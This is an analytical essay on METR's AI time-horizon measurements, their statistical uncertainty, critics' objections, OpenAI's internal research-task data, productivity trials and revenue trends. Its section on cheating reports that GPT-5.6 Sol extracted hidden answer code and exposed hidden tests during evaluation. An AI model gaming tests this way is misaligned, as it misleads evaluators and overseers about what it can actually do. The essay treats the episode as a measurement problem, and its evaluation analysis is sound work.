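METR used simulation to estimate how errors in task lengths affect time horizons. It added more random error to the lengths, recorded how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. This lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, or to 5 hours 20 minutes on private tasks alone. But adding as much error as the data already contain raised time horizons by anywhere from 0% to 150%, so METR does not treat the corrected figures as reliable. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent models' time horizons by only 10% to 15%.

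### When the model cheats

Cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol added another kind of uncertainty. METR (2026) tested the model in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate code that revealed the hidden tests. The model's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores the runs in which it cheated.

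| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes the model could not have done the task honestly, which may be wrong. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving such runs out removes several of the long tasks that matter most. The highest resulting figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at the recent rate of one doubling every 4.3 months.

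METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. That is a sensible way to assess one model, but because the assessment relies partly on the trend, it is not independent evidence that the trend continued.

### One model and the long-run slope

An error in one model's time horizon has less effect on a trend that spans many years. The table shows the trend from each of three older models to Opus 4.6, using Lee's rounded time horizons for the older models. For Opus 4.6, it compares METR's figure of 12 hours with the lowest figure above for the standard curve, 5 hours 20 minutes.

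| Starting model | Months to Opus 4.6 | Doubling time at 12 hours | Doubling time at 5 h 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2 seconds | 84 | 5.8 months | 6.3 months |
| GPT-4, 4 minutes | 35 | 4.7 months | 5.5 months |
| o1, 40 minutes | 14 | 3.4 months | 4.7 months |

Correcting for errors in task lengths increases the doubling time measured over seven years by 9%, and the doubling time measured over 14 months by 39%. METR fits its lines to more than two models, which reduces the effect of any one of them. But the correction barely changed the estimates for models before Opus 4.5, so it would reduce the apparent acceleration even in a fit to all the models.

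*You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* makes the related criticism that METR's data show a trend over several years but not over shorter periods. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months apart and clearly differ in ability, but their intervals overlap substantially. The criticism is slightly too strict, because all the models take the same tasks and so share some of the error. The METR researcher notes that comparisons between models are therefore somewhat more precise than you would expect from the separate intervals, though not precise enough to tell whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last.

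### Which curves remain possible

The data rule out linear growth in time horizons since 2019. A straight line through GPT-2 and o1, extended to February 2026, reaches about 48 minutes, and even the low end of Opus 4.6's confidence interval is six times that. The data also rule out a ceiling of about four hours on METR's tasks. In the original study, an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. Milder forms of faster-than-exponential growth remain possible.

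The ceiling could also be higher. If the best models are at 16 hours and the ceiling is 64, those models are only 25% below the matching exponential today. After three more doubling times, about 13 months at the recent rate, the S-curve would be at 47 hours and the exponential at 171.

If the data cannot show when a trend will end, Astral Codex Ten suggests assuming that it has about a 50% chance of lasting as long again as it already has. Under this rule, a trend that has lasted T years has a T/(T + t) chance of lasting another t years. Seven years of rapid AI progress would then have a 78% chance of continuing for at least two more. The faster growth since 2024 has lasted only about two years, so it would have only a 50% chance of lasting another two, and the forecaster still has to decide which trend to extend.

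Longer tasks would provide better evidence, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays its contractors at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR would also have to find a skilled programmer willing to spend a month on it.

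## Do the trends hold on work that was not built as a benchmark?

Even a month-long benchmark task would have a goal written down in advance and a way to score the result, while much paid work has neither. Most of the evidence about such work, which is more limited, shows that AI systems are getting better at it, but it is much less clear whether they are improving as fast as on benchmarks.

### METR's longer and more open-ended tasks

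METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that by early 2026 METR needed harder tasks, because most of the tasks used to estimate its original time horizons had taken contractors eight hours or less. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's new results for public models on work relevant to AI research.

The new suite adds tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR still rates difficulty by how long people need and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. If METR had to estimate the lengths of many of the longest tasks, as it did for Time Horizon 1.1, errors in those estimates would again affect the newest models' results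 most.

METR also included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models may do worse on open-ended tasks because reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is poorly defined or slow to appear, as when choosing a new research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did poorly on the open-ended ones.

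These results show that models are worse at some kinds of judgement than at programming, but not that their judgement is improving more slowly. To test that, METR would need to give the same tasks to older and newer models. The evaluation-design task would be of little use while every model scores zero. Scoring philosophical arguments could work better, because a model can get closer to human performance without reaching it.

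### Code that passes the tests

METR had already found a similar gap in software. It reports that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original study. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the result as a whole instead of scoring it with an automatic test.

A short study from March 2026 in METR's *Notes* found that software project maintainers would not have accepted about half of the solutions by recent agents that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. METR concludes that benchmark scores can overstate how useful agents are, at least without human feedback or more work to get the best out of them.

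The fact that maintainers reject some passing solutions does not necessarily change the trend. Suppose maintainers always accept half of the solutions that pass. If the pass rate rises from 40% to 80%, the share of acceptable solutions rises from 20% to 40%, so both double. Useful work would grow more slowly than the benchmark score only if maintainers accepted a smaller share of newer models' passing solutions.

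### Agents in a contest for people

METR also tested agents on a problem it did not design, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024, the volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR compared agents with the volunteers by calculating an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is the better choice. METR interviewed two of the most active volunteers and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of the volunteers' time had gone into ideas that failed.

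Six models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 for each run. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were not very original.

The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. At $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for about 22 hours of skilled work, although The Decoder calls these results underwhelming. Twenty-two hours is in the same range as the time horizons of the best models on METR's own tasks. METR stresses that its estimate of the cost of human work is very uncertain, so the match may be a coincidence.

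The newer models did better than the older ones, which supports the claim that AI systems are improving at real research problems. But two results above zero are too few to estimate a doubling time. The contest is also unusually easy to score, since the fastest entry wins, so it provides little evidence about work that needs judgement.

### What OpenAI reports about its own research

AI companies have the best data on how agents do in everyday work, but they decide what to publish. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report on the company (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). OpenAI has published more.

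In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can do clearly specified research under human direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't require a particular success rate.

OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, gives success rates for agents that worked without help. From March to October 2026, these rates rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI estimated both the task lengths and the success rates itself. If it judged success more leniently as the months went on, for example, progress would look faster than it was.

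The success rate also depends on the kind of work. The table combines figures from the update, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology outlet iXBT. The figures for the three broad categories cover August to October.

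| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| **Broad categories** | |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| **Specific tasks** | |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

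Agents did worst at writing a kind of code, and better at communication and analysis. You would not expect this if they were simply good at whatever a program can check. Task length may be part of the reason, because answering a question is usually quicker than building a system.

OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents, which would also affect the trend. Suppose staff delegated only easy tasks in March, and agents completed 40% of them. In October, agents completed 80% of the easy tasks, but staff also gave them an equal number of hard ones, of which they completed 30%. The overall rate would have risen only 15 points, to 55%, even though success on easy tasks doubled. Conversely, if staff learn what agents are good at and stop delegating everything else, the success rate rises even if the models don't improve.

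OpenAI's account is similar to METR's on judgement. According to iXBT, staff said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people. Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas, but one pre-training specialist said an agent had suggested important ones. TechRadar adds that an agent's seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

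### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam used this kind of data to argue that time-horizon charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He also used a similar chart of success by task length, covering a single period, which Google DeepMind published when it released Gemini 4 Argon.

Naam compares models' 80% time horizons on benchmarks with the length of real task that agents complete 80% of the time. The highest 80% horizon on METR's chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. For newer models, he estimates the horizon from capability scores, assuming that it doubles with every 5 ECI points. The real-task length was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and errors in the agents' tools.

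The benchmark estimates are about 6 hours, which is 41 times Google's figure, and about 9 hours, which is 33 times OpenAI's. Naam calculates that *AI 2027*, a scenario that the leaders of AI Futures published in 2025, overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

Time horizons could be much shorter on real work than on benchmarks and still grow exponentially. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If both were doubling every 4.3 months, AI would reach each time horizon on real work about 22 months after reaching it on benchmarks. In METR's comparison across domains, time horizons were also much shorter for computer use than for programming, but they were growing at a similar rate.

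Naam's more important claim is therefore that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. He reports that from June to October 2026, OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. If he is right, forecasters who expect real work to follow the benchmarks after a fixed delay will be too early by a growing margin.

### What could explain the gap

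Some of the gap probably comes from whose time the researchers count. METR times people who are new to the code, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, adjusting for this difference could reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold. Naam is right that his gaps are larger than tenfold, but a remaining threefold gap would be much less surprising.

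The benchmark side of the comparison is also partly an extrapolation, because nobody has measured an 80% time horizon of 9 hours. OpenAI's 16 minutes is one-fifteenth of the 4 hours for Mythos Preview. The true gap is probably larger, because OpenAI's agents in October included newer models.

Real tasks can also fail for reasons unrelated to their length, and this lowers an 80% time horizon much more than a 50% one. Suppose that 15% of tasks are impossible because the instructions are ambiguous or a tool is broken. To complete 80% of all tasks, an agent then has to complete 94% of the possible ones, which raises the required odds of success from 4:1 to 16:1. If the agent's log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, the average on METR's tasks, its 80% time horizon falls to a fifth of its previous value and its 50% time horizon to two-thirds. If 20% of tasks were impossible,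 the agent could not reach 80% at any length.

Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for impossible tasks, and he says uncertainty about its size doesn't change his overall conclusions much. But he describes only the OpenAI figure as adjusted, so impossible tasks may explain more of the gap at Google.

METR does not claim that its time horizons apply to all work. It expects time horizons for economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, and it describes its own tasks as much "cleaner" than real work. Naam also acknowledges that *AI 2027* warned of a possible gap. His evidence on the size of the gap is therefore a good argument against reading METR's chart as a description of work in general, but not against the chart as METR explains it.

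These explanations can account for a growing gap only if something changes over time. If maintainers are always ten times faster than newcomers, or 15% of tasks are always impossible, the time horizon is shorter but its doubling time stays the same. The gap could grow because staff change what they delegate or because progress is slower on real work.

### Two growth rates from the same data

How fast the gap is growing also depends on the success rate. OpenAI's four headline percentages are enough for a rough extrapolation, but not a measurement. The two groups of tasks have geometric midpoints of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, so they are about one doubling apart.

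The March success rates of 23% and 13% correspond to log-odds of −1.21 and −1.90, a drop of 0.69 for each doubling of task length. Extending this line to shorter tasks puts 50% success at 51 minutes, about 1.7 doublings below 2.8 hours, and 80% success (log-odds of 1.39) at 13 minutes, another two doublings down. In October, the log-odds were −0.16 and −0.62, so the line was flatter, falling by 0.46 per doubling.

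| Required success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold | 19 months |

Measured by the length of task they complete 50% of the time, the agents' progress on OpenAI's research tasks is almost as fast as on most benchmarks, but measured at 80% it is about as slow as METR's estimate for Tesla's self-driving. The two rates differ, even though they come from the same agents and tasks, because the agents' log-odds of success improved more on the longer tasks (by 1.28) than on the shorter ones (by 1.05). The log-odds therefore fall less steeply as tasks get longer, so raising an agent's success rate from 50% to 80% requires much shorter tasks.

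The figures for 80% are much less reliable, because they lie far outside the range of two to eight hours. The 80% time horizon would be 28 minutes if the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, and 7 minutes if it had been 38%. An error of three percentage points could turn slow growth since March into a doubling or a halving. The same error would leave the 50% time horizon between 2.0 and 2.3 hours. Naam's figure for OpenAI is also 16 minutes, but the match is partly coincidental because his figure includes an upward adjustment.

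OpenAI has a benchmark index for its own models, similar to the ECI. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year on Epoch's index since late 2024, though the two aren't directly comparable because they use different benchmarks. If 5 points on OpenAI's index also correspond to one doubling, seven months of progress should have multiplied time horizons by 3.8. By the rough calculation, time horizons on real research tasks grew 2.6-fold at a 50% success rate and 1.3-fold at 80%. Progress on real work was therefore slower than on the benchmarks at both rates, but only slightly at 50%.

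Which success rate matters depends on how much work a failure creates. An agent that succeeds half the time is useful if a researcher can see at a glance that a run has failed and start it again, but even 80% may not be enough if somebody has to check the code line by line.

The same October line predicts that OpenAI's "research intern" would succeed at about 17% of its longest tasks, which take 24 hours of work, or three working days. That rate is compatible with the claim that the system "can" carry out such tasks, but it would fail at about five out of six of them, which is too unreliable for most people to want in an intern.

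### Trials with software developers

Success rates do not show how much time people save, because they leave out the time spent writing instructions, checking results and fixing mistakes. Productivity trials include that time, and they don't require a scale of capability because they measure people's work directly.

METR's first trial found that AI models of early 2025 slowed experienced developers down by 19%, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, an online summary. Todd notes that METR also found engineers greatly overestimated how much more productive AI had made them. Lewis cites a later gain of about 20%, which would mean that AI's effect on speed improved about 1.5-fold while the time horizon grew fivefold. The comparison shows how little we can infer about output from a time horizon, since an agent can become able to do much longer tasks while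 people still spend most of their day on other things.

This is also a reason to be careful with what AI companies' employees say about their own tools. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The answers show that staff value the agents highly, but they are self-reports and have the same weakness as the developers' estimates in METR's trial.

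Trials are becoming harder to run as people change how they work. According to iXBT, by mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over 10% were running at least 16. When a developer supervises four tasks at the same time, it is hard to measure how long each one took.

In one note, METR also examines whether records of developers' sessions with coding agents can put an upper limit on the productivity gain, using 5,305 sessions by its own staff. These records show what the agent produced but not what the person would have done without it. If an agent makes a chart that would have taken a person two hours, it saves two hours only if the person would have made the chart anyway.

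A pilot that METR published on 30 November 2026 avoids some of these problems by giving everyone the same task. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster, according to *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish version of its research notes. The pilot compares two models, so it cannot show how much either helps relative to no AI. But if METR repeated it on the same task with each new generation of models, the results would show a trend in how useful the models are to people.

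Counts of finished work can also exaggerate productivity gains. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. In another METR note, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. Even on this favourable reading, productivity may have risen much less than code output.

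### What people pay for

Revenue is the outside check that depends least on researchers' choices. Todd calls it his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. He reasons that if companies spend more on AI, it is probably more useful to them, and that competition from freely available models tends to keep prices below what it is worth to customers.

By Todd's growth rates, the combined revenue of frontier companies doubled every 7.2 months in 2024, 5.4 months in 2025 and 4.0 months in early 2026. These figures are close to METR's doubling times, but revenue and task length need not grow at the same rate. A model that can do tasks twice as long might bring in ten times as much revenue if the improvement is enough for companies to trust it, or hardly any more if it isn't.

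Revenue can also change much faster than the models do. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised growth rate of 81-fold. Todd doubts that this could continue, because there is not enough computing power to serve so many customers. The median OpenAI researcher used 62% more agent time in October than in September, measured at list prices. At that rate, usage would grow more than 300-fold in a year, far faster than anyone would claim the agents were improving.

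The price of computing power gives another hint of demand. Todd reports that the cost of renting AI chips had been falling by about 30% a year, but rose by 30% in the four months before he wrote. If AI systems do more valuable work, companies should be willing to pay more for the chips that run them. However, a shortage of chips would also raise the price.

The share of firms that use AI is a cruder measure, because it counts a firm that uses a chatbot for a few emails the same as one that uses AI for most of its programming. It also cannot exceed 100%, so, like a benchmark score, it must eventually flatten, even if AI systems keep improving and the firms that already use them do so for more of their work.

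## How should a forecaster weigh agreement against criticism?

Most published criticism of AI progress charts is about one measure, METR's time horizon. Some critics conclude that forecasters should ignore it, and its defenders reply that many other measures show similar growth. How much a fault in the time horizon should change a forecast depends on what the fault would affect and whether the other measures share it.

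### Level, rate, shape and range

A criticism of a measure can be about its level, its growth rate, the shape of its curve or the range of work it covers.

| Subject of the criticism | Example | Effect on a forecast if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Human testers took twice as long as experts would | Every date moves back by the same delay |
| Rate | Developers train newer models more heavily on similar tasks | The delay grows |
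| Shape | Growth will level off | Near dates hardly change, but distant ones may never arrive |
| Range | All the tasks are in software | The dates apply only to software |

If a chart overstates every time horizon by a factor of k, and the true time horizon doubles every T months, this error in level makes the forecast too early by T · log₂ k months.

| Overstatement | Doublings | Delay at 4 months each | Delay at 7 months each |
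|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 13 months | 23 months |
| 33-fold | 5.0 | 20 months | 35 months |
| 100-fold | 6.6 | 27 months | 47 months |

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates a 33-fold gap between benchmarks and OpenAI's research tasks. He accepts that exponential growth would close even a 100-fold gap in about seven doublings. An overstatement that seems to discredit a forecast may therefore make it only two or three years too early, provided that the gap stays constant.

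A growing gap causes much larger forecast errors. In the next table, the time horizon on a benchmark starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, while the horizon on real work starts at 29 minutes, 33 times shorter.

| | Reaches 16 hours | Reaches 1,024 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | now | in 24 months |
| Real work, doubling every 4 months | in 20 months | in 44 months |
| Real work, doubling every 8 months | in 40 months | in 88 months |

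In the middle row, real work is always 20 months behind the benchmark, so a forecaster who has measured the delay once can correct every later date. In the bottom row, the delay grows from 40 months to 64, which a single measurement would not reveal. OpenAI's figures on its own research tasks don't show which row is closer to the truth.

### The human testers

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's chart is too flawed to use. He objects most strongly to the data on how long the tasks take humans. METR recruited 140 engineers for HCAST, mainly through its staff's professional contacts. The original study used 286 successful attempts on 97 tasks, or about three per task. Witkin argues that nobody can generalise from so few people with the same connections.

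He also objects that METR paid by the hour, so slower work earned more. But the bonuses he describes rewarded speed, so working slowly paid off mainly for people who had no hope of being the fastest. For an engineer on $75 an hour and a task that takes people four hours on average, success earned a bonus of half the hourly rate times the average length, or $150, and being the fastest earned another $300. An engineer who finished first in three hours would get $675 in total, and one who succeeded in five hours without being the fastest would get $525.

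*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* suggests the opposite bias, arguing that leaving out failed attempts made the times for hard tasks too short. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so the level could be too high or too low.

The long-run growth rate is much harder to get wrong. From GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon grew from 2 seconds to 12 hours in seven years, a factor of 21,600. If the true doubling time were a year, the horizon would have grown only by a factor of 128. For that to be true, METR's times for long tasks would have to be about 170 times too long relative to its times for short ones. Neither hourly pay nor a small group of testers could plausibly cause an error of that size.

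The recent speed-up is more vulnerable to measurement error. From o1 to Opus 4.6, the time horizon grew 18-fold in 14 months. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would have grown fourfold. The acceleration would therefore disappear if the lengths of tasks of around 12 hours were overstated 4.5-fold relative to those of around 40 minutes. The lengths of most of the long tasks are only estimates, and an error of that size is at least conceivable.

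Thomas Kwa makes the same distinction when answering critics on METR's behalf. He stands by the long-run trend because the longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest. But he passes on a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that systematic errors in the lengths of long tasks could distort the measured acceleration in 2025.

### Unrealistic tasks and public answers

Witkin's second objection relies on METR's own account of how its tasks differ from real work. Programs score the tasks, which involve no other agents and take place in environments that rarely change unless the model changes them. Few tasks limit resources or penalize a single mistake. METR rated its longer tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors, and no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result.

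Witkin's point would have made a more modest headline, but it describes the models of early 2025, when the best time horizon was about an hour. Kwa and colleagues also found similar, though noisier, growth when they sorted the tasks by messiness. If messiness always reduces the log-odds of success by the same amount, Witkin's point concerns the level of capability rather than its growth rate. It would bear on the growth rate if developers concentrate their training on clean tasks, because newer models would then improve less on messy ones.

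Witkin also points out that about a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. He could identify 35 of the 46 groups of similar tasks in METR's study. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks. He worries that nobody can then distinguish ability from memory.

METR's later test without the public tasks partly answers this worry. Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by the equivalent of about three months of progress, assuming the horizon doubles every four months, and most other models' horizons fell by much less. The test shows that public tasks did not create the trend, though it cannot rule out an effect from training on private tasks of the same type.

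### The 50% bar

After METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is little evidence of reliability. He also stressed that the chart covers only software tasks, so it does not show that Mythos can do most things that take a person 16 hours. A year earlier, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had criticised the design of METR's study.

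Marcus accepts that the 80% chart has the same general shape as the 50% chart, so the choice between them mostly affects the level. If time horizons double every four months, a horizon that is four to six times shorter at 80% means a delay of eight to ten months.

Stricter standards would delay the forecast further. If a model's log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, the average on METR's tasks, its 99% time horizon is about 200 times shorter than its 50% one. Opus 4.6's horizon would fall from 12 hours to under four minutes, and a forecast for 99% reliability would be 31 months later than one for 50%. Nobody can check this estimate of the 99% horizon. Kwa estimates that measuring it would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Marcus is therefore right that there are no data at 99%, and Kwa agrees that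 some work needs success rates of 98% or more before it is worth automating.

The delay is constant only if the 50% and 80% time horizons grow at the same rate, and individual models can depart from this pattern. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 set a record of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50%, but its 80% time horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as older models'. However, METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers. Kwa explains that success on very hard tasks can flatten the curve, which lowers the estimated 80% time horizon even if the model is no worse at easier tasks.

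On the range of tasks, METR's defenders can cite the studies of mathematics, science questions and computer use, which found similar growth rates. This answers part of Marcus's objection, but the studies still cover only computer work with checkable results. Kwa himself estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

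The Decoder also recommends a critique by Shashwat Goel and reports that METR's test has only 14 samples. The original suite had 170 tasks, and the 14 that Goel counts are the ones that take people between one and four hours. Most of the record-setting models of 2025 had time horizons in this range, so their results depended heavily on those few tasks.

If a model succeeds on nine of these 14 tasks instead of seven, its log-odds of success rise by 0.59. With a slope of 0.6, that is about one doubling of the time horizon, or four months of progress. The effect on METR's curve is smaller because it also uses the other tasks. Lee quotes a similar warning from METR's David Rein about Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

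Goel adds that METR has published descriptions of the tasks. Many are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems, and a developer could raise its models' time horizons by training on similar problems. He does not accuse any company of doing this to raise its score, since developers have other reasons to want models that are good at such work.

The two parts of his critique need different corrections. More tasks would make each model's result more precise. But more tasks of the same kind would not correct for targeted training, which could make the measured growth rate higher than the actual rate for work that developers neglect.

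### What nine agreeing measures are worth

Defenders of the time horizon often answer such criticisms by pointing to other measures. A forecaster can weigh that answer using Bayes' rule, which multiplies the starting odds between two hypotheses by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

One hypothesis is that AI systems are improving at computer work in general about as fast as the benchmarks suggest. Another is that they are improving much more slowly, and that faults in the tests explain the rest of the apparent progress. Suppose each of nine measures favours the first hypothesis by 3 to 1. If their errors are independent, the nine together favour it by 3⁹, or about 20,000 to 1. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.7, the nine measures are worth only about 1.4 independent ones, and together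 they favour it by less than 5 to 1.

| Correlation between errors | Independent measures | Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 50% | Probability, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 20,000 to 1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 18 to 1 | 95% | 82% |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 4.5 to 1 | 82% | 53% |

The calculation assumes that the errors follow a bell curve, that every pair is equally correlated, and that their size and correlation are the same under both hypotheses. The 3 to 1 ratio is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the correlation. But the gap between 20,000 and 4.5 is so large that the correlation matters far more than the number of charts.

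A cruder calculation avoids most of these assumptions. If there is a 10% chance that a shared fault would make all nine measures rise this fast without a matching improvement in AI, their agreement can favour the first hypothesis by at most 10 to 1. Adding a tenth measure with the same fault would not raise that limit.

Completely refuting one of the nine measures lowers the likelihood ratio only from 18 to 17 if the correlation is 0.3, and from 4.5 to 4.4 if it is 0.7. A criticism lowers the ratio much more if it reveals a fault that the other measures share. If it persuades a forecaster that the correlation is 0.7 rather than 0.3, the ratio falls from 18 to 4.5, even with all nine measures still in use.

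These odds are about the speed of improvement. The evidence that newer systems are better at all is far stronger, because a shared fault in the measurements would have to explain the entire rise to overturn it.

### Which criticisms spread to other measures

The table shows which criticisms of the time horizon also apply to Epoch's index and to AI companies' revenue.

| Criticism | Time horizon | ECI | Revenue |
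|---|---|---|---|
| Few, unrepresentative human testers | Yes | No | No |
| Success only half the time | Yes | No | No |
| Few tasks at the limit of the best models | Yes | Partly | No |
| Public answers | Partly | Partly | No |
| Tasks that developers can train on and programs can score | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Growth may level off | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Witkin's strongest objection, which is to METR's human testers, therefore does not apply to the ECI. It also does not apply to AISI's cybersecurity trend, because AISI used its own experts. But his objection to unrealistic tasks applies to nearly every benchmark.

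In replies to readers at Transformer, which published an edited version of his article, Witkin argues that the other time-horizon studies cannot support METR's because they have "too many correlated sources of error". He says that many of their human completion times are guesses, that their tasks are also unrealistic, and that AI companies train intensively for all of them.

The first reason is weaker than the other two because two measures can have the same kind of fault without having the same error. If one researcher guesses the lengths of programming problems and another those of mathematics problems, one may guess too high and the other too low, and averaging reduces the error. Training for every benchmark raises all the scores together, and unrealistic tasks push every level in the same direction, so averaging removes neither error.

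Witkin told the same readers that they should learn nothing from METR's chart, though he accepts that it is decent evidence that AI is getting better at software engineering. He claims that the noise hides how fast AI is improving. That claim is too strong for the seven-year trend, because it would take a 170-fold error to turn that trend into yearly doubling, but it is reasonable for small differences between recent models.

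Marcus's objection to extrapolation applies most widely. He compares forecasters to someone who sees a baby double in weight in its first months and expects it to become a trillion-pound adult. He applies this comparison to the time horizon and to a forecast that Anthropic's revenue will reach $2 trillion in 2030. Replacing benchmarks with economic data removes several measurement errors, but it does not show how long growth will last.

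### How past extrapolations did

In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 60 minutes. The table shows what that horizon would have grown to, at several doubling times, by the release of Opus 4.6 just over 11 months later.

| Doubling time | Predicted time horizon in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| 207 days (METR's original long-run trend) | 3.2 hours |
| 5 months | 4.8 hours |
| 4 months | 7.2 hours |
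| 3 months | 13.8 hours |
| **Measured** | **about 12 hours** |

The long-run trend's prediction was too low by a factor of almost four, and the trend would not have reached 12 hours until March 2027. Even the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6, 5 hours, is above the prediction. The 207-day doubling time comes from METR's original tasks, while the 12-hour estimate comes from the revised suite and includes the March 2026 correction. But METR found the same long-run doubling time, 196 days, with the old and the revised estimates, so the new tasks alone probably do not explain the miss.

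METR noted in its original study that growth might have sped up in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months. *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out that only six data points supported this at the time. The measured value is within the range these rates imply, so the short, noisy trend predicted it better here than the long, stable one.

Short trends can also fail badly. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper* includes a METR reply about an early version of the chart, which used only HCAST tasks and models released within six months of each other. Extending that trend by 12 months gave a 95% interval from 30 minutes to two years. A longer record is less affected by noise than a short one, but slower to reflect a change in the rate.

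People who know the field well have also been surprised. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by someone who now works at METR, describes forecasts for software engineering that felt "much too conservative" about a month after the author made them. The old trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Opus 4.6 had passed half of that by February. FrontierMath Tier 4 also saturated surprisingly quickly.

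The *AI 2027* scenario, by contrast, predicted progress that was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as they had predicted. With more data, they raised that estimate to about 75% in July 2026. The original estimate also depended on how they combined the predictions. When they calculated the pace for each prediction separately, the mean was already 75% and the median was 84%.

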